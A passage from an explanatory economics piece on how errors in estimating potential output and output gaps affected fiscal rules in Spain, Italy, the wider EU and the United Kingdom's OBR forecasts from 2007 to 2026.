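The later revision to potential output accounts for only about 2 of those 11 points, since it lowers the starting surplus from 2.4% to 0.4%. The stimulus accounts for some of the rest, and much of what remains was probably revenue lost when the housing boom ended, which the formula counts as a structural deterioration even if the government has done nothing. Better estimates of potential output would have made Spain's position in 2007 look less comfortable, but they wouldn't have shown how much the budget depended on housing.

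In 2009 the Commission switched from recommending stimulus to recommending cuts, and Spain had to correct its excessive deficit between 2010 and 2013. The Council of the European Union's *Council Opinion on the updated stability programme of Spain, 2009-2013* (2010) acknowledged that public spending had softened the contraction in the private sector, but concluded that the government could not continue this support without further damaging its finances.

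Spain was still applying stimulus measures in early 2010, but in May, after Greece accepted a rescue, the Spanish government cut public sector wages and froze pensions. It later raised VAT and income tax, and wrote a structural balance rule into the constitution. Spain raised VAT again in 2012, when the euro area agreed to lend up to €100 billion to recapitalise Spanish banks.

From 2010 to 2013 the structural balance, as measured at the time, improved by about 1.5% of GDP a year, three times the Pact's usual pace of 0.5%. The improvement totalled 6 points, but the output gap widened from −3.6% to −8.1%, which added 2.4 points to the cyclical part of the deficit. The actual deficit therefore fell by only 3.6 points. Spain had loosened its budget in a boom and was tightening it in a deep slump, the pattern that structural rules are supposed to prevent.

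Burriel and his co-authors find little evidence that bad estimates also caused the tightening. The Commission hardly changed its figures for 2009 and 2010, so Spain's structural position was about as weak as it had appeared when the cuts began. (Some economists reply that austerity itself lowered potential output and so made the original estimates look right.) The errors were larger in the next few years. The Commission later raised its estimate of potential GDP for 2012 by 1.6 points, and statisticians found that output had fallen by 3.9% between 2010 and 2013, not 2.7%. Spain's structural position had therefore improved more in 2011 and 2012 than estimates showed at the time.

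The estimates did harm mostly before the crisis, when they gave the government no reason to save more. Better estimates might not have changed what the government did. A structural surplus of 0.4% would still have met the objective, and it is hard to argue for tax rises when the actual budget is in surplus. The collapse in construction and the trouble in the banks would also have strained the budget under any rule.

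### Fifteen countries, and a challenge to the usual explanation

Spain was not unusual in having its structural balance overestimated during the boom. Burriel and colleagues made the same comparison for 14 EU countries and the United Kingdom. The average revisions, in points of GDP, were:

| Period | Structural balance | Recorded balance, without one-offs | Cyclical component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2015 | −0.55 | −0.27 | +0.29 |
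| 2003–2007 | −1.29 | −0.48 | +0.81 |
| 2008–2015 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.04 |

The first column is the second minus the third, apart from rounding. Over the whole period, the average error was about as large as the Pact's benchmark improvement of 0.5% of GDP a year. In the boom it was more than two and a half times that benchmark. Average real-time structural balances before 2008 were close to zero, so the Pact seemed to require little further adjustment. The average error for those years ranged from zero in Germany to 4.5 points in Greece.

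Economists usually explain such errors by pointing out that nobody can observe potential output. The table suggests that this is only part of the explanation. About half of the average revision for 2003–2015 came from the recorded balance, which governments and statistical offices are supposed to be able to measure. Most of the other half came from corrections to GDP. These added 0.27 points to the cyclical component, while changes to potential output added only 0.09. (Smaller items subtracted 0.08.)

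Corrections to GDP have this effect because statistical offices tend to underestimate growth at first in expansions, which makes the first estimate of the gap too low. They did so in every country in the study except Greece. They tended to overestimate growth in recessions, but expansions are more common, so the errors did not cancel out.

The finding is a useful correction, since better estimates of potential output would not have fixed bad deficit figures. But the large revisions to recorded balances before 2008 were concentrated in Greece, Portugal, Belgium and Austria. The median revision to the recorded balance in 2003–2007 was only −0.15 points, against +0.74 for the cyclical component, so in a typical country during the boom most of the error still came from misjudging the cycle.

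GDP and potential output are also harder to separate than they look, because economists use GDP to estimate potential output. When statisticians raise past GDP, the estimate of potential output may rise or stay the same, depending on the method. If it stays the same, the study attributes the change in the gap to GDP data, although the method also affected the result.

The Commission's errors in estimating potential output also mostly cancelled out when averaged over thirteen years, because it tended to overestimate towards the end of expansions and underestimate towards the end of recessions. The individual errors could still be large, especially around turning points, when past growth is a poor guide to future growth. An underestimate several years later could not help a government that had relied on an overestimate to set its 2007 budget.

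Potential output was the main source of Spain's error in 2007, even though it contributed little to the average error for all countries and years. Spain's recorded balances needed little correction, and 2007 was a turning point after unusually fast growth. Across the 15 countries, estimates of potential output for that year tended to be cut most in those where growth later slowed most.

Corrections to GDP still mattered in Spain earlier in the boom. In 2005 the statistical office adopted a new base year for the national accounts, which raised estimated growth for 2001–2004 by about half a point a year. The Commission lowered its estimates of Spain's potential GDP for 2003–2007 by an average of 2.0 points, while the average output gap rose by more than 3.2 points. The lower potential GDP therefore accounts for less than two-thirds of the change in the gap.

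In the 15-country data, each extra percentage point of initially reported GDP growth was associated with a later upward revision of about 0.2 points of GDP in the cyclical component, a pattern that might have served as a warning. For a country growing at 3.8%, as Spain was in 2007, the fitted line implies a revision of about 0.8 points, compared with 2.0 points in the illustrative calculation above. A correction based on growth alone would have been in the right direction but less than half as large as needed, and economists could estimate the relationship only after the boom had ended.

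## The dispute over the European Commission's estimates for Italy and Spain

The European Commission overestimated Spain's potential output before 2008. After the crisis, critics argued that it was making the opposite error by mistaking the effects of a long slump for permanent losses. In their view, this made deficits look structural and pushed governments to cut spending while unemployment was very high. Much of the dispute was about how the Commission estimates structural unemployment.

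### How unemployment enters potential output

The Commission's production function excludes the structurally unemployed from the labour an economy can use. If the workforce is 100 and the NAWRU (its structural unemployment rate) is 10%, potential employment is 90. If the NAWRU rises to 11%, potential employment falls by 1.1%, to 89. Labour has a weight of about 0.65, so potential output falls by about 0.7%. Actual output does not change, so the output gap rises by about the same amount.

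The Commission infers the NAWRU from wages. Let u be the unemployment rate and u* the NAWRU. Until 2014 the central equation was:

change in the growth rate of nominal unit labour costs = −β × (u − u*)

Nominal unit labour costs are what employers pay for the labour in each unit of output, and β is a positive number that economists estimate from the data. According to this equation, growth in these costs keeps slowing as long as unemployment is above its structural rate.

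Suppose that labour costs have been growing by 3% a year, and that in a recession their growth drops to zero and stays there. In the first year the equation shows unemployment far above its structural rate. In the second year cost growth has not slowed any further, so the equation shows no gap and all the unemployment counts as structural, however high it is. (The Commission combines the equation with a statistical filter, so the actual estimate moves more gradually than this.)

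This is roughly what went wrong in Spain. In autumn 2013 the Commission put the structural unemployment rate at 25% for 2014 and forecast 26.6% for 2015. Actual unemployment was about as high and had begun to fall. Gechert, Rietzler and Tober (2014) point out in *The European Commission's New NAIRU* that, on these estimates, Spain would soon have had a "tight" labour market with more than 20% of its workforce unemployed.

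The Commission's new equation uses real unit labour costs, which allow for price changes:

growth of real unit labour costs = α × last year's growth − β₁ × (u − u*) + β₂ × (last year's u − u*)

In the example, if prices rise by 1% a year while nominal labour costs stay the same, real labour costs keep falling by 1% a year. Low wage growth is therefore enough for the new equation to keep counting some of the unemployment as cyclical, whereas under the old equation wage growth had to keep falling.

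### What the change of 2014 was worth to Spain

When the Commission adopted the new equation in May 2014, its estimate of Spain's structural unemployment rate for 2015 fell from 26.6% to 20.7%. The equation accounted for 4.8 of the 5.9 points, and newer data probably explain the rest. The effect on a structural rule is large. The following calculation assumes an output gap of −2% under the old estimate, a semi-elasticity of 0.5 and an objective of a structural balance of zero.

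1. Under the old estimate, the cyclical component is 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so the government may run a deficit of 1% of GDP.
2. Across the EU, each point off the NAWRU lowers the output gap by 0.65 points on average. A cut of 5.9 points lowers it by about 3.8, to −5.8%.
3. The cyclical component is now 0.5 × (−5.8) = −2.9, so the government may run a deficit of 2.9% of GDP.

The permitted deficit rises by 1.9% of GDP although nothing in the economy has changed. At the European benchmark of 0.5% a year, that is nearly four years of tax rises or spending cuts. The effect in Spain was probably larger than the average suggests. Potential employment there rose by 8%, from 73.4 to 79.3 of every 100 people in the workforce, which would raise potential output by about 5% and the permitted deficit by about 2.5% of GDP.

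Spain did not gain all this room at once because it was still in the excessive deficit procedure. Under that procedure, the Commission judged Spain's yearly fiscal effort after removing the effect of any change in estimated potential growth since the original recommendation. The new method changed this corrected measure by less than 0.1% of GDP. The correction protected governments from sudden changes in their obligations, but it also held Spain to requirements based on the abandoned estimate.

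Gechert and his co-authors doubted that the new equation had solved the problem. They ran the Commission's own software for Spain, France and Germany, changing either labour costs or unemployment by a typical amount, and found that the estimated structural rate still mostly followed actual unemployment. Changing unemployment in the last year of the data moved the structural rate almost one for one, while changing labour costs in that year hardly affected it. Even if Spain's real unit labour costs had fallen by 10% in every year from 2009 to 2016, its estimated structural rate would have stayed above 13%.

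Latvia is an extreme example of how much the Commission's estimates of structural unemployment can change. In 2007 Latvian wages were growing by more than 30% a year, yet the Commission estimated the structural rate at 6.1%, about the same as actual unemployment, and projected that it would fall to 3.7% by 2011. Unemployment instead reached 19.5% in 2010, and the Commission then projected a structural rate of 22.2% by 2014. Unemployment began to fall the next year, and the Commission again had to revise its estimate drastically.

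### Four estimates for Italy

Other institutions estimate the same quantities, and comparing the results shows how much they depend on who calculates them. *Uncertainty over output gap and structural-balance estimates remains elevated* (2019), a post by the economist Zsolt Darvas for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives the following figures for Italy in 2018. The last column shows how long Italy would have needed to reach its objective of a zero structural balance if the balance improved by 0.5% of GDP a year.

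| Source of estimate | Output gap | Structural balance | Years to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | −0.1% | −2.2% of GDP | 4.4 |
| IMF | −0.9% | −1.7% of GDP | 3.4 |
| OECD | about −1.5% | −1.4% of GDP | 2.8 |
| Italian government | about −1.5% | −1.4% of GDP | 2.8 |

The Italian government had an obvious interest in a large negative gap, but the OECD, which did not, reached about the same figure. Italy's case was not unusual. In the 18 countries for which Darvas had estimates from all three international institutions, the highest and lowest estimates typically differed by about 1.7 percentage points for the output gap and about 1% of GDP for the structural balance.

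Darvas also measured how much each institution and government revised its own figures. After one year, the typical revision to a structural balance was about 0.5% of GDP, up or down, which is the same size as the yearly improvement the rules required. A revision could therefore cancel a government's full adjustment on paper, or make a government that had done nothing appear to comply. Revisions stayed this large even during the fairly calm recovery of the later 2010s. He concluded that the EU should drop rules based on structural balances altogether.

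### The campaign against "nonsense" output gaps

In 2019 Robin Brooks, chief economist of the Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for the financial industry, began campaigning on social media against what he called "nonsense" output gaps. Bruegel's *The campaign against 'nonsense' output gaps* (2019) reviews the argument. Brooks and his colleague Greg Basile found it implausible that official estimates gave Germany and Spain roughly the same output gap, since output per person had grown by more than 10% in Germany since 2007 and hardly at all in Spain. They also pointed to low inflation in countries such as Italy, where inflation should have been rising if the economy had no spare capacity.

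To show the effect of a different assumption, Brooks and Basile supposed that the crisis had permanently removed 5% of potential output, and that potential growth in Italy and Spain had since continued at a third of its earlier rate. This gave a far higher estimate of spare capacity than the official figures. The calculation illustrates the disagreement more than it settles it, because they chose the 5% and the one-third themselves.

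The historian Adam Tooze joined the campaign in *Output gap nonsense* (2019). With Italian unemployment still close to 11%, he thought it absurd to place Italy at about the same point in the business cycle as Germany. He accepted that Italy had serious structural problems, from its schools to its public administration, but doubted that they had all suddenly become bad enough to explain the slump after 2008. He also feared the political effects, since nationalist parties could easily ridicule officials who said such an economy was working at full capacity.

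Some economists sympathised with the criticism of the estimates but not with the policy it might lead to. Fabio Ghironi agreed that the method had a problem, but wrote that the Italian government's planned deficit spending would do little for growth and would damage its credibility. Under the fiscal rules, a larger negative output gap permits a larger deficit, whatever the government spends the money on.

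Better evidence for the critics came from the OECD economists Yvan Guillemette and Thomas Chalaux, who measured how closely estimates of potential output follow actual growth. The Commission's estimates followed it most closely, just ahead of the IMF's, while the link was less than half as strong for the OECD's. One possible reason is that the OECD adjusts the inputs to its estimates for the business cycle, using data such as surveys of spare capacity, before it smooths them. So the problem seems to lie at least partly in the Commission's method, not only in the difficulty of estimating potential output.

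### Whether pessimistic estimates confirm themselves

Antonio Fatás, an economist at the business school INSEAD, made the more serious charge that if officials underestimate potential output in a slump, their policies can reduce it until it matches their estimate. In *Europe's fiscal policy doom loop*, he found that when euro area GDP came in 1% below expectations, forecasters cut their estimates of potential output by 0.65% to 0.85% within a year.

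In a rough example of how the process could work, output starts at its potential and then falls 4% in an unexpected recession that does not affect potential output.

1. Forecasters lower their estimate of potential output by three-quarters of the surprise, or 3%. They see an output gap of about −1% instead of −4%.
2. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, the structural balance looks 1.5% of GDP worse than it is, and the government cuts spending by that amount.
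3. If each euro of cuts lowers output by one euro, output falls by another 1.5%. Forecasters lower potential output by a further 1.1%, which adds almost 0.6% of GDP to the apparent structural deficit.
4. The slump lasts longer. Some of the unemployed lose their skills and firms put off investment, so the economy's real potential falls. Economists call this lasting damage hysteresis.

Years later, economists find that output never recovered and see no reason to raise the early estimate. Fatás believes that this describes the euro area between 2010 and 2014, when governments made a first round of cuts, output was lower than expected, and a second round followed. Fatás (2021) adds in *Potential Output, Cyclical Scars and Fiscal Policy* that "we will never find out" whether the pessimism was justified, since the damage makes the mistaken forecast come true.

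If Fatás is right, the usual test of an estimate is unreliable in a slump, because small revisions can mean either that the estimate was accurate or that the policy did enough harm to make it come true. This problem affects how to interpret the finding by Burriel and colleagues that structural balances for 2009–2013 were revised little. Among the five countries that tightened most sharply (Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain), only Greece and Spain had their balances revised up, by about 1% of GDP. Their structural deficits in 2009 had been 14.6% and 8.7% of GDP. Burriel and colleagues doubt Fatás's explanation because hysteresis would have to be very strong for the effects to remain fully visible ten years later.

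The size of the deficits supports this doubt up to a point. With a semi-elasticity of 0.5, potential output would have had to be about 17% higher than the Commission estimated for Spain to have had no structural deficit in 2009. If the Commission had underestimated potential output by 5%, which would be a very large error, the structural deficit would still have been more than 6% of GDP. Spain would have needed to make cuts under almost any estimate. Fatás's argument is most plausible when applied to the speed and depth of the cuts, which pessimistic estimates could still have affected.

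A more recent paper, *Potential Output Pessimism and Austerity in the European Union* (Kuang and Mitra, 2025), shows that the process is at least coherent. In its model, policymakers learn about potential output from events. A recession makes them too pessimistic, so they cut spending, which deepens the recession and strengthens their pessimism. But including this mechanism in a model doesn't show how much of the actual slump it caused. High public debt also forced governments to act, as Darvas points out for Italy, where he thinks the role of the estimates needs further research.

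Fatás's practical conclusion does not depend on settling the matter. If errors in a slump do lasting damage, it is better to risk overestimating potential output than risk underestimating it. That is reasonable advice for 2010, but would have been bad advice for Spain in 2006, and officials don't always know which situation they are in.

### The Commission economists' reply

Commission economists answered the campaign later in 2019 in the VoxEU column. They defended the estimates on four grounds.

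The first reason for a common method was equal treatment. Every estimate of potential output is open to argument, so if governments could choose their own, each would choose the one that suited it. The EU therefore agreed on a common method about twenty years earlier. Equal treatment is a strong reason to have one method, but countries did not all use the same version of it. After 2014, seven countries, including Italy and Germany, kept the old unemployment equation because the new one gave similar results for them.

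The Commission's formula is the same for every country, but it is less accurate where unemployment changes more, because its estimates of structural unemployment follow actual unemployment. Carnazza and Tomasone (2025), in *A time-varying approach to assessing fiscal cyclicality*, compared the structural unemployment rates the Commission published at the time with its later figures. The differences were very small in Germany and five other core countries but much larger in Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, where unemployment had risen and fallen more.

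Carnazza and Tomasone also found that stricter fiscal rules went together with more procyclical budgets in those four countries, a pattern largely hidden in revised data. Part of this pattern may be an artefact of their method. They use the same output gap to measure the business cycle and to adjust the budget balance, so an error in the gap makes budgets look more procyclical than they were. The finding is consistent with the critics' case but does not prove it.

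The economists' second argument was that their output gaps agreed with other evidence. Colleagues at the Commission had taken seven widely used indicators: price inflation, wage inflation, the current account balance, GDP growth, short-term unemployment, a survey measure of economic slack, and the use of industrial capacity. They extracted the movement these shared and compared it with the official output gap. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Portugal, the two series rose and fell together from 2000 to 2018. Inflation and the current account, on which critics relied heavily, turned out to be poor guides to the cycle.

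This is good evidence that the official method identifies booms and slumps, at least in hindsight, but weaker evidence about the size of the output gap. Two series can be perfectly correlated even if one is always two points below the other, and the dispute over Italy was about whether its gap was roughly zero or substantially negative.

The economists were more persuasive about Brooks's comparison with Germany. Over twenty years, actual and potential output had both grown about three times as fast in Germany as in Italy, so the two countries' average output gaps could be similar despite the difference in growth. Slow growth alone does not show that an economy has spare capacity. But Darvas replied in Bruegel's *Why structural balances should be scrapped from EU fiscal rules* that this only explains why the gaps could be equal. For 2019, the Commission estimated both gaps at about −0.25%,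 while the OECD estimated Italy's to be 2.4 points below Germany's and the IMF estimated it to be 1.8 points below.

Darvas also rejected their suggestion that inflation was low partly because structural unemployment had fallen, which kept wage growth down. He pointed out that a fall in structural unemployment raises potential output, so it should have made the output gap more negative. Instead, the Commission's estimate of the gap for the euro area had risen from −3.1% in 2013 to +0.5% in 2018. Core inflation, which leaves out volatile prices such as energy, had stayed at about 1% throughout.

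Their third argument was that the rules relied mainly on changes in the output gap. A country that had not reached its objective had to improve its structural balance each year, and a constant error does not affect the measured improvement. If the Commission put the gap at 0% in one year and +1% in the next when the true figures were −2% and −1%, it would still measure the change correctly. But the rules still used the level to judge whether a country had reached its objective and whether times were good or bad. The errors were not constant either. Darvas found that revisions to the yearly change in the structural balance were also between 0.5% and 1% of GDP.

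### What judgement costs

The fourth ground was that nobody had intended the Commission to apply the estimates mechanically. When the finance ministers adopted the common method in 2002, they welcomed a "non-mechanistic" use of it. Since then the Commission had adopted what its economists call constrained judgement, which allows it to consider other indicators when deciding how fast a country must adjust, if they suggest that the official output gap is implausible. It used such flexibility to reduce the requirements for Spain and Slovenia, among others.

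The Commission can use its judgement to correct an obvious error, and a rule that treated 26% unemployment as normal clearly needed correcting. But a finance ministry preparing its budget then no longer knows what it must do to comply, because it has to predict both the official estimate and whether the Commission will depart from it. Other governments cannot easily tell whether a departure reflects evidence or political pressure, which weakens the equal treatment that justified a common method.

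The Commission economists acknowledged that predictability and discretion were in tension, and that many people now considered the rules too complex. Darvas cites harsher criticism from EU institutions. The European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission, warned that complexity raised doubts about transparency and equal treatment, and the European Court of Auditors concluded that the permitted deviations eroded the rules' targets.

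Discretion can also introduce a bias, because governments have good reason to ask for leniency when an estimate is too strict but no reason to complain when it is too lenient. In Spain in 2008, officials who suspected that the estimate was too favourable still approved the budget. If judgement mostly relaxes requirements, it loosens the rule on average, even when each decision is defensible. Specifying in advance which indicators justify a departure, in which direction and by how much, would limit that bias and make decisions easier to predict, but it would also add complexity.

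### Why average growth is a safer basis than the level

Another way to reduce the damage is to rely less on the estimate. The spending limit that the EU added in 2011 compared growth in public spending, excluding interest, with the average growth of potential output over ten years. This period was centred on the current year, so it included both past and forecast years. Governments could spend more if they raised taxes, but had to spend less if they cut them.

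If the estimate of potential output is 3% too high in every year, the structural balance is wrong by 1.5% of GDP (assuming a semi-elasticity of 0.5), but the estimated growth rate of potential output is correct because the error cancels out. If the estimate is instead correct at the start of the ten years and 3% too high at the end, average growth is overestimated by about 0.3 percentage points a year. With public spending at 45% of GDP, the government can then spend about 0.14% of GDP too much in the first year (0.3% of 45%), which is less than a tenth of the error in the structural balance.

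Under the growth limit, the error accumulates, and if nobody corrects it for ten years, spending ends up about 3% too high. That excess is 1.35% of GDP, nearly as large as the immediate error in the structural balance. Because the error grows slowly under the growth limit, economists have several years to notice it before it becomes expensive.

A spending limit also avoids the question of which tax revenue is permanent. Extra receipts from a housing boom reduce the deficit but don't allow more spending. The limit would not have protected Spain completely, because the Commission had also overestimated potential growth during the boom. A ten-year average of potential growth responds slowly to a temporary surge, but it protects much less against a boom that lasts twelve years.

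### What remains in the rules adopted in 2024

The rules that the EU adopted in 2024 go further in this direction, since they judge compliance mainly by the growth of net public spending. If a country keeps to its spending path in a given year, a later revision to the output gap cannot by itself put the country in breach for that year. But the Commission still needs an estimate of potential output to decide what that path should be.

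The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *From Potential Output to Full Employment*, which summarises a 2026 paper by Romaniello and Stirati, explains how estimates of potential output still affect the permitted path. The Commission derives that path from a debt sustainability analysis, a projection of public debt that depends heavily on how fast potential output will grow. If the Commission underestimates that growth, it will ask for a tighter path. The rules also still require some countries to improve their structural primary balance, which is calculated using the output gap. Carnazza and Tomasone similarly warn that the new spending measure could carry over the old bias, because it still relies on variables that move with the business cycle.

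The projection also assumes that the process Fatás described does not occur. The Commission assumes that cuts worth 1% of GDP reduce output by 0.75% at first, but that the effect disappears within three years and leaves potential output unchanged. It projected that Italy's public debt would be 139.7% of GDP in 2029. A 2025 estimate by Ciccone, which treats the loss of output as permanent, put it at nearly 152%. The figures differ because of an assumption about potential output that nobody can check when the government agrees to its plan, and the plan then lasts four or five years, or up to seven in some cases.

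Romaniello and Stirati would replace the estimate with an observable target, an unemployment rate of 4.5% by 2029, and set public spending at whatever level is needed to reach it. Anyone could check whether Italy had hit the target, but not whether 4.5% was attainable without rising inflation, which the structural unemployment rate was meant to indicate. Using the Commission's figure for the effect of spending on output, their plan would start with a deficit of 7.3% of GDP and bring debt to about 152% of GDP in 2029. It would therefore commit Italy to heavy borrowing at the outset based on another estimate of what its economy can produce.

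## The United Kingdom, where one independent office makes the estimate

In the EU, governments helped choose the method that measured their own compliance. Until 2010, Britain's finance ministry, the Treasury, produced the forecasts that showed whether the government was on course to keep its own rules. That year, the new coalition government handed the official forecast and the estimate of the output gap to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The three members of its Budget Responsibility Committee make the main judgements in each forecast and answer for them publicly.

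### The mandate of 2010

In June 2010 the government set itself a "fiscal mandate" to balance the cyclically adjusted current budget by the end of a rolling five-year forecast. The current budget is revenue minus all spending except net investment, so the government could still borrow to build roads or hospitals. The cyclical adjustment works the same way as in a structural balance. A second target required public debt to be falling as a share of GDP in a fixed year, 2015–16.

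The OBR had to judge whether the government had a better than 50% chance of meeting each target under existing policies. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2011) explains how it estimated the output gap for this purpose. One method combined business surveys of spare capacity, and another extracted the movement common to surveys and wage growth. The committee compared the results with other forecasters' estimates and settled on a figure.

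Potential output then followed from the gap, whereas the European Commission calculates potential output first and the gap from it.

### How the estimate changed in November 2011

In March 2011 the OBR expected the output gap to widen to around −4% that year. The economy then grew much less than forecast, which would normally leave more spare capacity. But by the third quarter output was only about 2.5% below potential, judging by the indicators. The OBR concluded that potential output had grown by only about 1% a year since the end of 2009. If it had grown by the 2.35% a year the OBR previously assumed, the gap would have been −4.7%.

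The OBR also stopped assuming that potential growth would return to normal immediately, and now forecast 1.2% for 2012, 2.0% for 2013 and 2.3% from 2014. This slower recovery lowered its forecast of potential output in 2016 by about 1.5%, and its revised estimate of the starting point took off about another 2%, making 3.5% in total.

The OBR used a semi-elasticity of 0.7, so a cut of 3.5% would worsen the adjusted balance by almost 2.5% of GDP. The OBR's own breakdown put the damage at just over 2%, still enough to turn the expected surpluses into deficits:

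| Cyclically adjusted current balance, % of GDP | March 2011 forecast | November 2011, before new measures | November 2011, with new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | +0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| 2015–16 | +0.8 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 2016–17 | not yet forecast | −0.3 | +0.5 |

Shortly before the forecast came out, Ward (2011) argued in *UK fiscal slippage due to "output gapology" not current overshoot* that the delay in closing the deficit came from the new estimate of the economy's capacity, not from recent borrowing. The OBR's figures support him. For 2015–16, lower potential output reduced the balance by 2.1% of GDP, while other changes to forecast revenue and spending raised it by about 0.2%.

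### What the government did about it

The government had planned to freeze total spending in real terms in 2015–16, and it now extended the freeze to 2016–17. This was worth £15 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, and the middle column of the table already includes it. Further measures saved £8 billion in 2015–16 and £15 billion in 2016–17. Altogether, non-investment spending in 2016–17 would be £30 billion lower than if it had grown in line with the economy.

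*Analysis of the Autumn Statement 2011* (2011), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, concluded that the chancellor had been obliged to accept unwelcome news and, at least to a degree, to act on it. But the new measures barely changed borrowing before 2015–16. Together with the longer freeze, they offset only about 5% of the structural deterioration in 2014–15 and 30% in 2015–16, compared with 80% in 2016–17.

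The government could wait because the mandate's target year had moved from 2015–16 to 2016–17 between March and November. The OBR had lowered the chance of an adjusted surplus in 2015–16 from 70% to 40%, but the government was still on course to meet the mandate. The debt target had a fixed date, which gave the government less flexibility. The OBR expected debt to fall by 0.3% of GDP in 2015–16, but it would have risen by 0.2% without the new measures.

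Waiting had an economic advantage, because the OBR expected growth of only 0.7% in 2012 and immediate cuts would have risked the kind of self-confirming slump that Fatás described. But a government that waits can promise cuts four or five years ahead and postpone them again when the time comes.

The OBR acknowledged that the government would no longer be on course to meet the mandate if potential output was another 0.75% lower. It had just lowered its estimate of potential output by more than four times that amount. The think tank IPPR (2011) showed that successive estimates of the output gap for 2011 went from about −3.1% in June 2010 to −3.9% in March 2011 and −2.7% that November.

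### Why an unadjusted target still depends on the trend

Since October 2024 the mandate has applied to the current budget without any cyclical adjustment. The rule still depends on an unobservable quantity, because the target is for a future year and the OBR has to forecast how large the economy will be. It estimates potential output and assumes that actual output gradually returns to it. In the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, the output gap is −0.3% in the target year, 2029–30, and zero by 2031. Forecast GDP in the target year, on which forecast tax revenue depends, is therefore almost the same as estimated potential output.

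The estimate depends heavily on trend productivity growth, the rate at which output per hour would grow without booms and slumps. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its assumption by 0.3 percentage points, according to GB News' *Economy alert*. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* puts the new assumption at 0.7% in 2026, rising to 1.0% in 2030.

A rough calculation shows what such a cut does to revenue.

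1. Growth that is 0.3 points lower for four years leaves the economy about 1.2% smaller.
2. The OBR expects revenue of about £1.5 trillion in 2029–30. If revenue shrinks in proportion to the economy, the government loses about £18 billion a year.
3. The government sets most departmental budgets in cash, so they do not shrink with the economy, and most of the loss goes straight into the current balance.

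The OBR's own test implies a somewhat larger effect. In that test, cutting productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points added about £40 billion to borrowing by 2030–31, and cutting it by 0.3 points added £24 billion. Ruth Gregory of the consultancy Capital Economics had estimated that even a 0.2-point cut could cost about £20 billion. All these figures cover only the effect of the change in trend productivity growth, but wages and prices also affect revenue and can offset part of the loss.

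By comparison, adjusting for the cycle would make little difference. With the OBR's 2011 semi-elasticity, the adjustment for an output gap of −0.3% is about 0.2% of GDP, or £7 billion.

The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, raised taxes by £26 billion in the November 2025 budget and doubled the margin against the mandate to £21.7 billion, GB News reported. That was a deliberate increase in caution, but another cut of the same size to the productivity forecast could use up nearly all of the new margin.

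One clear advantage of an unadjusted target is that statisticians will eventually publish the actual current balance for 2029–30. But the government meets the mandate if the OBR forecasts a surplus, and the mandate now applies to the third year of each forecast. In October 2024 and March 2025 the OBR expected the first surplus in 2027–28. It moved the date to 2028–29 in November 2025 and to 2029–30 in October 2026. All four forecasts still showed a surplus in 2029–30.

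### The revisions of 2026

The October 2026 forecast reduced the margin to £15 billion and the probability of meeting the mandate from 59% to 56%. This time, higher interest costs and inflation caused most of the reduction, while the OBR left its estimate of medium-term potential output broadly unchanged. It expects trend productivity growth to rise from 0.7% in 2027 to 1.1% in 2031. That includes a boost from artificial intelligence of 0.2 points a year by the medium term, though the OBR considers the size and timing of this boost highly uncertain.

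After the OBR had closed its forecast to new data, the Office for National Statistics changed how it measures working hours. It had been underestimating how much holiday people take. The change lowered its estimate of hours worked and raised its estimate of average growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year.

This revision to past figures is twice the size of the 0.3-point cut the OBR had made to its forecast. The cut was not necessarily a mistake, because tax revenue depends more on output per worker, and the estimate of its growth rose only from 0.6% to 0.7% a year. The OBR will decide in its next forecast whether to change the trend.

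### The OBR's record

The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The latest assessment, *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), covers the financial year 2024–25. In March 2024 the OBR forecast borrowing of £87 billion for that year, but actual borrowing was £152 billion. Much of the difference came from persistent inflation, higher interest rates and a later decision to increase departmental spending. The errors in the OBR's forecasts of real GDP growth for that year were smaller. Its March 2023 forecast was 0.6 percentage points too high, and its March 2024 forecast was 0.3 points too low.

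The OBR can only revise its earlier estimates of the output gap. In November 2011, for example, it changed some of its indicators and also decided that the gaps since the end of 2009 had been about 0.5 points narrower than it had thought.

Productivity is easier to check, and the OBR was much too optimistic about it. In November 2011, even after its large downgrade, it expected trend growth in output per hour to recover to 2.2% a year by 2015. Actual growth over 2010–2024 was less than half that, even on the new, more favourable measure. The OBR lowered its productivity forecast again in November 2017 and in 2025. In October 2026, its review of the new hours data found that the data make its past forecasts look less over-optimistic in some years.

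The OBR reported in both 2011 and 2026 that ministers and officials had not pressed it to change its conclusions, so political pressure is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that the OBR kept expecting growth to return towards its rate before the financial crisis. Its central forecast also assumes no new shocks, and the OBR notes that large shocks tend to be bad ones. The IMF's forecasts for the euro area had a similar weakness.

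Other forecasters sometimes did better. City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* reported in 2025 that the OBR expected growth of 1.9% in 2026, while forecasters in London's financial sector expected 1.1%. By October 2026 the OBR had lowered its figure to 1.2%. In 2011, too, its estimate of future potential output was in line with or above those of the main international institutions. Two comparisons are not a full record, but they suggest that the OBR's forecasts were still optimistic after independence removed the political motive for optimism.

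Ministers also kept some influence over the result. They choose the targets, and the OBR has to assume that they will carry out their stated policies. The October 2026 forecast therefore includes revenue from an increase in fuel duty planned for July 2027, whether or not the increase happens. The Treasury receives the forecast before the budget, so the chancellor can choose measures that meet the target by a small margin.

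### The case for one office, and the case against

A single office can keep its estimates consistent with one another. In 2011 the OECD put the British output gap at −3.6%, compared with the OBR's −2.5%. The difference was worth about 0.8% of GDP, as much as all the new measures for 2016–17, so a government free to choose its estimate could have avoided those measures by using the OECD's. But the OECD's figure for potential output in 2016 was about the same as the OBR's, so it expected slower growth between those years. A chancellor who combined the OECD's gap with the OBR's growth forecast would have been more optimistic than either institution. The OBR must use one set of assumptions for growth, revenue and spending, and publish its reasons.

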